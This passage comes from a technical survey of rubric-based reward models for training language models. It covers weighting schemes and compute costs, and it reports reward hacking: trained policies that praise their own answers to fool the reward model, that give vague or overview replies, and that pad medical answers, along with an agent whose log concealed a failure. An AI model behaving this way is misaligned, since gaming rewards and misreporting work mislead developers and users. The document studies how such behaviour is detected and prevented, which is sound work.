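where Y is 1 if the response satisfies the criterion and 0 otherwise. The gain Δₖ is the average difference in score between responses that satisfy the criterion and responses that don't. In a weighted sum, satisfying criterion k therefore adds wₖ · Δₖ, so equal weights don't produce equal influence. With Mistral-7B as the judge and log P(Yes) − log P(No) as the score, the gains averaged 22.0 with a standard deviation of 9.3. A criterion one standard deviation above the average counted about 2.5 times as much as one the same distance below it.

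The researchers then used the true labels to rescale the scores so that every gain was 1. The share of groups that the judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Dividing by a smaller gain leaves more noise, as in the example of tact. If two criteria have noise of about 1 and gains of 2 and 20, rescaling reduces the noise to about 0.5 and 0.05.

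Their alternative limits extreme scores. For each group of responses, a program sorts the scores on all the criteria together, splits them into a low and a high cluster, and finds the median of each. It then raises any score below the lower median to that median, and lowers any score above the upper median to the upper median. If the medians are −8 and 10, a score of 30 becomes 10, while a score of 4 stays the same.

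| Score used in the sum | Groups ranked correctly, Mistral-7B judge | Groups ranked correctly, Qwen3.6-27B judge | Writing score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.3% | 84.9% | 45.8 |
| Yes or no | 31.4% | 62.8% | not tested |
| Probability | 74.6% | 85.1% | 48.5 |
| Clipped | 77.2% | 85.4% | 52.2 |

The last column shows results with Mistral-7B as the policy, which scored 43.3 before training. Clipping improved the ranking only slightly but had a clear advantage in training across three runs per method. Yes-or-no verdicts did badly because they produce many ties, which count as errors.

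In these ranking tests, the correct order depends only on how many criteria each response satisfies, so every criterion counts equally. Using the dataset's official importance weights lowered the share of correctly ranked groups in four of ten settings and raised it in four, but these tests can't show whether the official weights are good.

### Five ways to get one number

#### A weighted sum

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, label each criterion by importance and give it a fixed weight: 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.8 for avoiding a common pitfall. The reward is the total weight of the criteria a response satisfies, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

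Suppose the shop's rubric has one essential criterion, agreement with the return policy, along with two important and two optional ones. The weights add up to 3.0. A reply that wrongly promises 60 days but satisfies everything else scores 2.0 / 3.0 = 0.67. A reply that gives the correct period but satisfies only one other criterion, an important one, scores 1.7 / 3.0 = 0.57. The wrong reply scores higher because lesser criteria can make up for an essential one. To prevent this, the essential criterion needs a weight above 2.0, the combined weight of the other four.

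*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B on summed medical rubric scores raised its score on criteria like those used in training from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria written by doctors, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The reward for meeting a criterion doesn't depend on how hard it is to meet, so the policy gains reward more reliably by adding easy advice than by getting a difficult decision right.

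#### A required criterion

The shop can instead give zero to any reply that contradicts the policy and use the weighted sum only for the rest. This rule needs a meaningful pass mark, so it suits yes-or-no labels or defined levels better than Bradley-Terry scores.

Its weakness is that all failing replies get the same reward. If the policy satisfies the required criterion 10% of the time, all eight replies will fail in 43% of groups, leaving GRPO no reward differences to learn from in those groups. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists among its design rules for GRPO that the reward should vary whenever replies differ in quality and that partial credit shouldn't collapse into pass or fail. A softer version multiplies the sum by 0.1 when a reply fails the required criterion. In the shop's rubric, a failing reply then scores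 at most 0.07 and a passing one at least 0.33, so accuracy still comes first, but failing replies can get different scores.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* extends the idea to groups of criteria, giving credit for a group only if a response satisfies every criterion in it. Grouping the medical criteria this way, without changing them, recovered about a third of the loss on the doctors' criteria. The full method also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria and 35.0 on the others. Both scores were better than the plain sum's, but the first was still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

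#### Priorities written into one criterion

A developer can also write the order of priority into a single criterion, as Yu and colleagues did when they ranked correctness above detail and formatting. The model then returns one score, so the developer doesn't have to reconcile offsets or scales. But the developer can't see which aim lowered the score or check whether the model applied the stated order.

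#### One criterion at random

Another option is to draw one criterion for each prompt and score every response by it. If criterion k has probability pₖ, the expected reward is the weighted sum Σ pₖ · r(cₖ, x, y). Responses to the same prompt must share a draw, or the offsets won't cancel. The individual rewards are noisier, and a criterion with a probability of 5% affects only about one prompt in twenty.

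Sampling one criterion per group isn't quite equivalent to summing the scores if the training algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, as GRPO usually does. The division standardises each criterion separately, so spelling no longer dominates tact just because its scores differ more between responses. The closest example is the policy training by Wang and colleagues, in which each training example came with one principle. The reward model applied that principle to every response, but the policy never received it.

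#### One rating for the whole rubric

Finally, a judge can read all the criteria in one call and give a single rating, which Gunjal and colleagues put on a scale from 1 to 10. This lets the judge treat a false return period as more serious than several missing courtesies, but it hides the verdicts on individual criteria and leaves more room for a halo effect.

Whole-number ratings also produce ties. *Judging the Judges* (2026) avoids many of them by calculating an expected rating from the judge's token probabilities. A judge that gives 4 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4 has an expected rating of 4.4. The method combines the expected ratings of two judges and gives more weight to the more confident one.

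### The cost in model calls

The number of calls differs widely between these rules:

| Rule | Calls for N responses and K criteria | N = 8, K = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of separate scores | N × K | 48 |
| Required criterion first | between N and N × K | 8 to 48 |
| Priorities in one criterion | N | 8 |
| One criterion at random | N | 8 |
| One rating for the whole rubric | N | 8 |

Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt and had 7.5 criteria on average, so scoring each criterion separately took about 120 calls per prompt, while scoring the whole rubric at once took 16. Developers can also score a few criteria per call. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) puts up to four in each call, which would reduce the 48 calls in the table to 16.

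In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), the judge scores each checklist item 25 times from 0 to 100, and the average is less noisy than a single score. A response judged on six items therefore needs 150 scores, and producing them takes most of the method's computation.

### Separate scores against one rating

Gunjal and colleagues compared scoring each criterion separately with scoring the whole rubric at once. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts, and did the same for science. OpenAI's o3-mini or GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each prompt using a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. They tested the trained models on HealthBench, which scores medical responses against rubrics written by doctors, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

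Two newer projects made similar comparisons. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model trained for 200 steps with each kind of reward. *MatrixReward* (2026) compares responses in pairs, either on each criterion separately or on all of them in one call.

| Source | Test | Separate scores | Whole rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues, o3-mini rubrics | HealthBench | 25.6% | 31.1% |
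| Gunjal and colleagues, GPT-4o rubrics | HealthBench | 29.8% | 31.9% |
| Gunjal and colleagues, o3-mini rubrics | GPQA | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Gunjal and colleagues, GPT-4o rubrics | GPQA | 30.3% | 36.6% |
| *KMed-31B Technical Report* | HealthBench Hard | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| *KMed-31B Technical Report* | HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.8 | 31.9 |
| *MatrixReward* | Average of four benchmarks | 63.0 | 62.2 |

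Gunjal and colleagues conclude that a judge balances the criteria better than fixed weights do. But their comparison also changed the rating scale. With fixed weights, each criterion got a yes-or-no verdict, while the judge's overall rating had ten levels, so the judge could also give credit for partly meeting a criterion.

The wording of the pitfalls may have further disadvantaged separate scoring. The paper describes pitfalls as positive statements, such as that a response avoids misinformation, but one medical example in the paper reads "Does not mention the risks". If any criteria like this entered the sum with a positive weight, a response would have earned credit for leaving out the risks. A judge reading the whole rubric could probably tell that the criterion was meant as a pitfall.

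The KMed results suggest a different reason to prefer the overall rating. Separate scoring led to answers about twice as long, which satisfied 89.6% of the positive criteria in training, compared with 72.9% with the overall rating. The report suggests that an overall rating stops rising once further points no longer change the judge's impression, whereas a sum keeps rising with each additional criterion met. HealthBench also adds up points for individual criteria, so its unadjusted score rewards the same behaviour. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, replacing the sum with one rating for the same medical criteria recovered nearly 40% of the loss on the doctors' criteria.

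In *MatrixReward*, scoring each criterion in a separate call did 0.8 points better than scoring them all in one call per pair. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and separate scoring took 112 calls per group instead of 28. The single-call version used 74% fewer tokens.

The method of combining scores seems to matter less when the responses already exist. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and changed only how they were weighted and grouped. No scheme was consistently better, and one change in weighting gained only 0.27 percentage points with one of the judges. A policy in training can adapt to the combining rule and write more of whatever the rule rewards too much, which would explain why small differences in ranking can become large ones after training.

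### Reward specifications written before training

Weng and colleagues combine separate criteria, an overall rating and checks by ordinary code. Before training, GPT-5 writes a weighted rubric for each prompt, and a smaller model writes programs for requirements that code can check exactly, such as a word limit. The rubrics and programs stay fixed, so every response to a prompt is judged by the same requirements.

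During training, a judge scores each criterion as "yes", "part" or "no" and separately rates the whole response from 0 to 10 without the rubric. The reward combines the weighted rubric score s_r, the overall rating s_g divided by 10, and the share of code checks passed, s_c:

R = (s_r + s_c + α · s_g) / (2 + α).

If a prompt has no code checks, the reward is (s_r + α · s_g) / (1 + α), where s_r is the rubric score and s_g is the overall rating divided by 10. Weng and colleagues gradually reduce α, which sets the influence of the overall rating, during training. Dividing the rating by 10 keeps it from dominating just because its range is larger. But scores with the same possible range can still differ in influence. If overall ratings fall between 0.7 and 0.8 while rubric scores vary from 0.3 to 0.9, the rubric scores determine most comparisons.

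The code checks are exact, but a response can fail one and still get a higher reward than a response that passes them all. Suppose a condolence letter has four checks, α is 1, and one letter breaks the word limit but passes the other three. With a rubric score of 0.8 and an overall rating of 0.7, its reward is (0.8 + 0.75 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.75. A letter that passes every check but scores 0.6 on both the rubric and the overall rating gets a lower reward, 0.73.

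On RewardBench 2, the combined reward raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B as a judge from 66.3% to 78.1%, and the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 80.0% to 85.1%. The smaller model gained most, 19.4 points, on following precise instructions, where code checks should help most. Part of the improvement may come from GPT-5's knowledge, since the judges didn't have GPT-5's rubrics when working alone.

Weng and colleagues also trained four policies with this reward on 13,000 prompts. The policies' average scores over five benchmarks rose by 4.7 to 8.7 points. The main comparison is with the same models before training, so these gains show that the combined reward works but not that it beats a simpler one. Scoring eight responses on six criteria with this reward takes 56 judge calls if each criterion has its own call, eight more than separate scoring alone.

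## Training a policy on the conditioned score

Tests of reward models use responses that people or models wrote beforehand. During training, the policy writes new responses and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. After a while, the reward model is scoring text unlike anything in its tests, and it may be less accurate on that text than it was on the test responses.

### How training finds the gaps in a criterion

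The shop's criterion for return questions always gives the unhelpful reply "We accept returns of some products" the full score of 2. An untrained chatbot would rarely write this reply, so a test on ordinary replies might not include it. A specific answer about the headphones can score 0 by getting the return period wrong. If this criterion is the only reward, the vague reply scores above average whenever it appears beside replies with mistakes, and GRPO makes it more likely each time. The chatbot can learn to give the vague reply by trial and error, without receiving the criterion.

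The usual penalty for drifting from the initial policy slows this process but may not stop it. Sun and colleagues trained their policy to maximise

average reward − β · KL(trained policy ‖ initial policy),

where the KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's probabilities have moved from the initial ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this expression gives each response a probability proportional to

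initial probability × exp(reward / β).

The researchers set β to 0.02. Suppose one response in 1,000 exploits a gap in the criterion and scores 0.2 higher than the others, which all score the same. A test on 500 ordinary responses would miss the exploit 61% of the time. But at the optimum, training multiplies the odds of the exploit by exp(0.2 / 0.02), or about 22,000, so it makes up 96% of the policy's responses. Developers normally stop training well before the optimum, so the real share would be lower, but a fault that a test is likely to miss can still become common.

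### The principles that SALMON's developers added

SALMON's reward model takes its principles as text, so its developers could change what it rewarded without retraining it. They used it to train Dromedary-2, an assistant built on the open model LLaMA-2-70b. For each prompt, they drew three principles at random from a list of 14. They raised the odds of drawing the principle about consistent reasoning for reasoning prompts, and the one about ethics for prompts meant to provoke harmful responses.

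In preliminary experiments, Sun and colleagues noticed three unwanted behaviours:

- The policy often gave general advice instead of a concrete solution.
- It praised its own responses, which distorted the reward model's judgement.
- It taught more than the user needed, for example by adding similar worked examples after solving a maths problem.

Sun and colleagues wrote one new principle against each behaviour and added all three to the reward model's input alongside the randomly drawn principles. One was "The AI should avoid commenting its own response". With a prompt-only reward model, developers would normally have to collect new preference labels on the policy's latest responses. Sun and colleagues note that Anthropic updated its reward models and policies weekly for this reason, and that Meta collected new preferences weekly for Llama 2.

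They tested the new principles on pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In an adversarial version of the test, they added a sentence that praised the response as helpful, accurate and safe. These are the reward model's accuracies under different principles, with a prompt-only model for comparison:

| Principles in the input | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with self-praise |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompt-only model) | 71.8% | 56.3% |
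| Helpfulness | 72.1% | 17.3% |
| Safety | 59.2% | 15.0% |
| Against the unwanted behaviours | 69.8% | 89.8% |

An accuracy of 17.3% is far below chance, so the researchers presumably added the self-praise to the response that people had rejected, and the reward model usually preferred that response. The fault probably came from the training labels, which the initial policy had produced. When the researchers prompted that policy directly to choose the more helpful response, it chose correctly on only 20.0% of the pairs with self-praise.

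The new principles reversed the result, but 89.8% doesn't show better general judgement, because a model can find the right answer by penalising the sentence of praise if only the rejected response contains it. Accuracy on ordinary pairs was 2.3 points lower than with the helpfulness principles, so the change may have made the model slightly worse at judging them.

The evidence on the policy is weaker. Sun and colleagues call the new principles "markedly effective" but give no rates for the three behaviours before and after the change. Dromedary-2's score on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark with a maximum of 10, rose from 6.91 to 7.37 during reinforcement learning, but this reflects the whole training process, not just the new principles. The reward also included a length term separate from the principles. A response of 512 tokens gained 2.5 points on a general question and lost 1 point on a reasoning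 question. This penalty would also discourage extra examples after a maths solution, so the new principle may not be the only reason they decreased.

### Why this repairs only what someone has noticed

A new principle that prohibits one behaviour lowers the reward for that behaviour only. Suppose the policy in the earlier calculation has a second exploit, which also starts at one response in 1,000 and earns 0.15 more than an ordinary response. At the optimum, the first exploit makes up 89% of responses, the second 7% and ordinary responses 4%. If a new principle removes the first exploit's advantage, the second exploit's share rises to 64%. A developer who checks only for the first exploit would conclude that the new principle had worked.

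Finding the behaviours also depends on what people can see. Sun and colleagues wrote their three descriptions after inspecting the policy's outputs. Self-praise is easy to spot in a few responses, but a reader who doesn't know the subject can miss an invented fact in a fluent paragraph. The reward model must also be able to recognise a fault once someone has named it. Dromedary-2's training principles called for reliable and factual information, but the finished assistant still sometimes invented facts and made reasoning errors.

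Aims that the principles leave out can also suffer. In a smaller experiment, Sun and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-70b separately on principles for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They tested each version on multiple-choice questions about all three:

| Training principles | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Helpfulness | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
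| Honesty | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Harmlessness | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Training on each set of principles improved the policy by two or three points on the quality that set targeted. Training on harmlessness lowered helpfulness by four points, and training on helpfulness lowered harmlessness by three. The differences are small and come from 20 to 50 training steps, but they fit the general pattern that a policy can get worse on qualities the reward doesn't measure.

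### One principle for safe but helpful behaviour

One way to protect several aims is to rank them by priority in one principle. Yu and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B as the policy. They wanted it to refuse harmful requests, answer safe requests that look dangerous, and offer a gentle alternative when it refused. Their principle differed from the 200 they had written for training and testing RewardAnything.

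The RewardAnything paper trains a policy with GRPO on 2,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, without using the dataset's responses or preference labels. RewardAnything's scores are the only reward. For comparison, the paper trains a second copy in the same way with a Skywork reward model, chosen because it led the safety part of RM-Bench with 96.0% accuracy, against 90.2% for RewardAnything.

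XSTest, the main safety test, has 250 safe prompts, many of which resemble dangerous ones, and 200 unsafe prompts. A request for help killing a computer process, for example, is safe despite the word "killing". The policy trained with RewardAnything wrongly refused slightly fewer safe prompts than either the original Qwen3-8B or the Skywork-trained copy. It still refused most unsafe prompts, and more of its refusals were warm and suggested an alternative. Yu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 compare the three models' responses on MT-Bench, and it rated the RewardAnything-trained policy significantly better than the other two.

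The Skywork model was better than RewardAnything at picking the safer response in a test, but a policy trained on it didn't behave better by the principle's standards. This is plausible because an ordinary safety reward model may score a blunt refusal and a considerate one nearly the same. The written principle specified which refusal RewardAnything should prefer.

The MT-Bench result calls for some caution because GPT-4.1 was one of the four models that labelled RewardAnything's training data. A policy trained with RewardAnything may partly have learned to write responses that GPT-4.1 rates highly. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the written principle from that of the specially trained reward model. It would help to test Qwen3-8B without reward-model training as the judge, using the same principle, and to test putting the principle in the policy's system message without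 training the policy. If either worked as well, developers could avoid training a special reward model.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to predict everything a policy will do after training on a given principle. XSTest and MT-Bench measure behaviours the researchers already had in mind, so neither is designed to reveal new exploits.

### Checklists against ordinary reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* compares policies trained on different sources of reward. In the main experiments, the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two responses to each prompt. A 72-billion-parameter judge scored both responses on every checklist item, with help from programs for requirements that code could check. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and used DPO to make the higher-scoring response more likely.

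They repeated the procedure with two ordinary reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same 72-billion-parameter judge giving an overall score without a checklist. IFEval tests requirements that a program can check, such as formatting, and InFoBench tests more open-ended requirements:

| Source of reward | IFEval, strict | IFEval, loose | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5% | 75.0% | 78.1% |
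| Skywork | 68.0% | 75.8% | 82.0% |
| ArmoRM | 70.2% | 73.8% | 83.5% |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9% | 73.0% | 76.1% |
| Judge with checklists | 72.6% | 77.3% | 84.1% |

The loose version of IFEval makes small changes to a response before checking it. Training on Skywork's scores slightly improved the loose result but lowered the strict one by 4.5 points. The policy may have picked up presentation habits that broke exact requirements but that the small changes removed. This happened even though Skywork ranked fourth on RewardBench at the time.

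The last two rows best isolate the effect of the checklist because both average 25 scores from the same judge. The policy trained with checklists scored 8.0 points higher on InFoBench and 3.7 points higher on the strict version of IFEval. The checking programs probably account for part of the difference, since the judge without a checklist had none.

The paper's title is too broad, though. On AlpacaEval, which tests general chat, the policy trained on Skywork's scores beat the checklist-trained one by a large margin. The checklist-trained policy did better on FollowBench, another test of following instructions, where training on Skywork's scores made the policy worse. A checklist taken from the instructions seems most useful when success depends on following them. An ordinary reward model may capture more of the preferences about chat responses that people don't state in the prompt.

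A response can also touch on every item in a checklist without completing the task. In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. This resembles the general advice seen in SALMON two years earlier, even though the two projects used different models, rewards and training algorithms.

The researchers cited SALMON's added principles and similarly added one requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. To meet it, a response had to address the request directly, without unnecessary material, and in a tone that suited the context. This requirement combines at least two behaviours, so it would fail the atomicity check described earlier. A response that gives only an overview in a suitable tone might still earn partial credit.

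The early failure is notable because DPO gives a policy little opportunity to search for exploits. The training pairs were responses that the initial policy had already written. In GRPO, the policy writes new responses after every update, so it can build on an exploit as soon as the exploit starts to raise its score.

### How often a criterion rewards the wrong response

Before training, a developer can look for gaps in a criterion by having another model try to exploit it. Roy and colleagues measured how often such attempts succeed. For each criterion, a language model wrote responses meant to score high while violating the criterion's intent. A judge scored them, and a separate model, without receiving the judge's scores, checked whether the high-scoring ones violated the intent. The exploitation rate is the share of all attempts that scored high and violated the intent.

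With the criteria produced by PReMISE, 46.4% of attempts succeeded. After the researchers revised the criteria to address this weakness, 36.0% still succeeded. Agreement between judges barely changed (Krippendorff's α went from 0.531 to 0.519).

Of the criteria sources compared, Auto-Rubric had the lowest rate, at 30%, and the least agreement between judges. A criterion that judges apply consistently can therefore still be easy to exploit, because the judges may all accept the same empty response. Auto-Rubric's criteria were narrow and applied to few prompts, which may have made high scores harder to obtain by any means, but the comparison doesn't test this explanation.

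The exploitation rate doesn't predict how often a trained policy will misbehave. The attacking model received the criterion and was trying to exploit it, whereas a policy usually finds exploits by chance and may never find a particular one. But once a policy finds an exploit that works during training, it can repeat it across thousands of prompts. The rate is best used to compare two versions of a criterion under the same attack.

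The revisions mostly made the criteria stricter. They could limit which prompts a criterion applied to, list things that should not earn points, or cap the score of a response with a serious fault. For the shop, a cap might be "A reply that doesn't say whether this customer can return this product scores at most 0." This would prevent "We accept returns of some products" from earning a positive score.

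Roy and colleagues limited each revised criterion to at most 150 words and at most two clauses against gaming. Without these limits, a developer could add a prohibition for every new exploit until the criterion became too long to apply reliably.

### What company researchers report

Researchers at several companies have published work on using written criteria as rewards. The work on checklists was done at Apple, and Tencent's WeChat AI group helped develop RewardAnything. NVIDIA researchers trained a policy on the principles they had extracted from raters' comments. Roy and colleagues at Amazon point out that the same criteria are often used in benchmarks, data filtering and training, so one flaw can affect all three. The experiments mainly used open models and public data, so they are poor evidence of how the companies train their commercial products.

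In the 2026 medical experiment described earlier, training on summed rubric scores roughly halved the policy's score on the doctors' separate criteria. This is the strongest measured case of reward hacking in this literature. A developer who checked only criteria like those used in training would have thought the training had succeeded.

Shan and Shao compare this kind of failure to overfitting. A rubric is only one estimate of what a good response needs, and a policy can learn the quirks of that estimate. Their framework can average the reward over several rubrics for the same prompt. If one rubric for a condolence letter rewards length by mistake and two others don't, a long, empty letter gains less from the average than from the first rubric alone. But averaging doesn't help if one language model writes all three rubrics and makes the same mistake each time.

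Another option is to update the rubrics as the policy changes. *ADAPRA* (Naik, Chari et al., 2026) cites work from 2025 that did this during training to reduce reward hacking. Shan and Shao warn that the criteria may drift or that the policy and its evaluator may form a feedback loop. The score can then rise because the rubric has become easier to satisfy, even if the responses haven't improved.

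ADAPRA uses changing criteria to supervise an AI agent while it works on data science problems, but does not train the agent. In one case, the agent had to classify 158,538 voice clips. A wrong file path made every clip load as silence, so the agent gave them all the same label, and its written record showed no error. The supervising model found the problem by running checks on the files. A judge relying on the agent's own account would probably have missed it, much as SALMON's reward model accepted a response's self-praise.

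On 38 mostly tabular competition problems, adding the supervisor raised the agent's average leaderboard position by 8.2 percentile points, counting the best of five attempts. The agent was not trained on the supervisor's scores, so we can't tell from this result whether changing the criteria would keep a policy trained on those scores from exploiting them. But Naik and colleagues' rules for editing criteria are useful in training too. The supervisor must run and record a check for a criterion before adding it, and must record a reason when it retires one.

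### Monitoring a training run

A developer can start applying these lessons before training by keeping some criteria out of the reward. The shop could train on clarity, tone and agreement with its return rules, and hold back "The customer can tell what to do next." The held-out criteria should measure the same overall aim as the training criteria. Ideally, different people should write the two sets, which may otherwise have the same gaps.

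The second step is to have another judge, built on a different language model, score the same responses. At regular points in training, the policy answers a fixed set of prompts that it never trains on, and the developer compares the scores. Here are some invented averages on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Training step | Training criteria, first judge | Training criteria, second judge | Held-out criteria |
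|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.61 |

All three averages rise during the first 100 steps, which suggests a real improvement. In the next 100, the first judge's average rises by 0.13 and the second judge's by only 0.02, while the held-out score falls. The policy has probably begun to exploit the first judge. If the second judge's average had risen just as much, the problem would more likely be a gap in the criteria that both judges use.

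The third step is for people to read the highest-scoring responses, because exploits collect there. They should not see the scores, and they need the same material a careful judge would need, such as the shop's return rules. If 5% of the top-scoring responses share a fault, a random sample of 50 will include at least one example 92% of the time. For a fault in 1% of them, the figure is 39%. Reading some low-scoring responses also helps show which features raise the reward.

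Finally, the developer needs a rule for changing a criterion, decided before training so that one odd response doesn't prompt a rewrite. A reasonable trigger is that readers find the same fault in at least three of the 50 responses, or that the held-out score falls at two checks in a row. The developer then drafts a revision and tests it on saved responses that include the exploit. Roy and colleagues accept a revised criterion c′ in place of c only if

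F(c′) < F(c) and A(c′) ≥ A(c) − δ,

where F is the exploitation rate, A is the reliability of the scores, and δ is the loss of reliability that the developer will tolerate. Using α as the measure of reliability, their overall change from 46.4% to 36.0% would pass for any δ of at least 0.012. They measure both quantities on data held back from the revision, and they leave the criterion unchanged if no draft passes.

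The developer should also check that the new criterion still ranks ordinary responses correctly, since SALMON's added principles came with slightly less accurate rankings of such responses. If the exploit is already common, restarting from a checkpoint saved before it spread is safer than relying on further training to remove it. Scores under the old and new criteria aren't comparable, so the developer has to rescore the earlier checkpoints with the new criterion. If the repair moves a held-out criterion into the reward, someone has to write a replacement held-out criterion.
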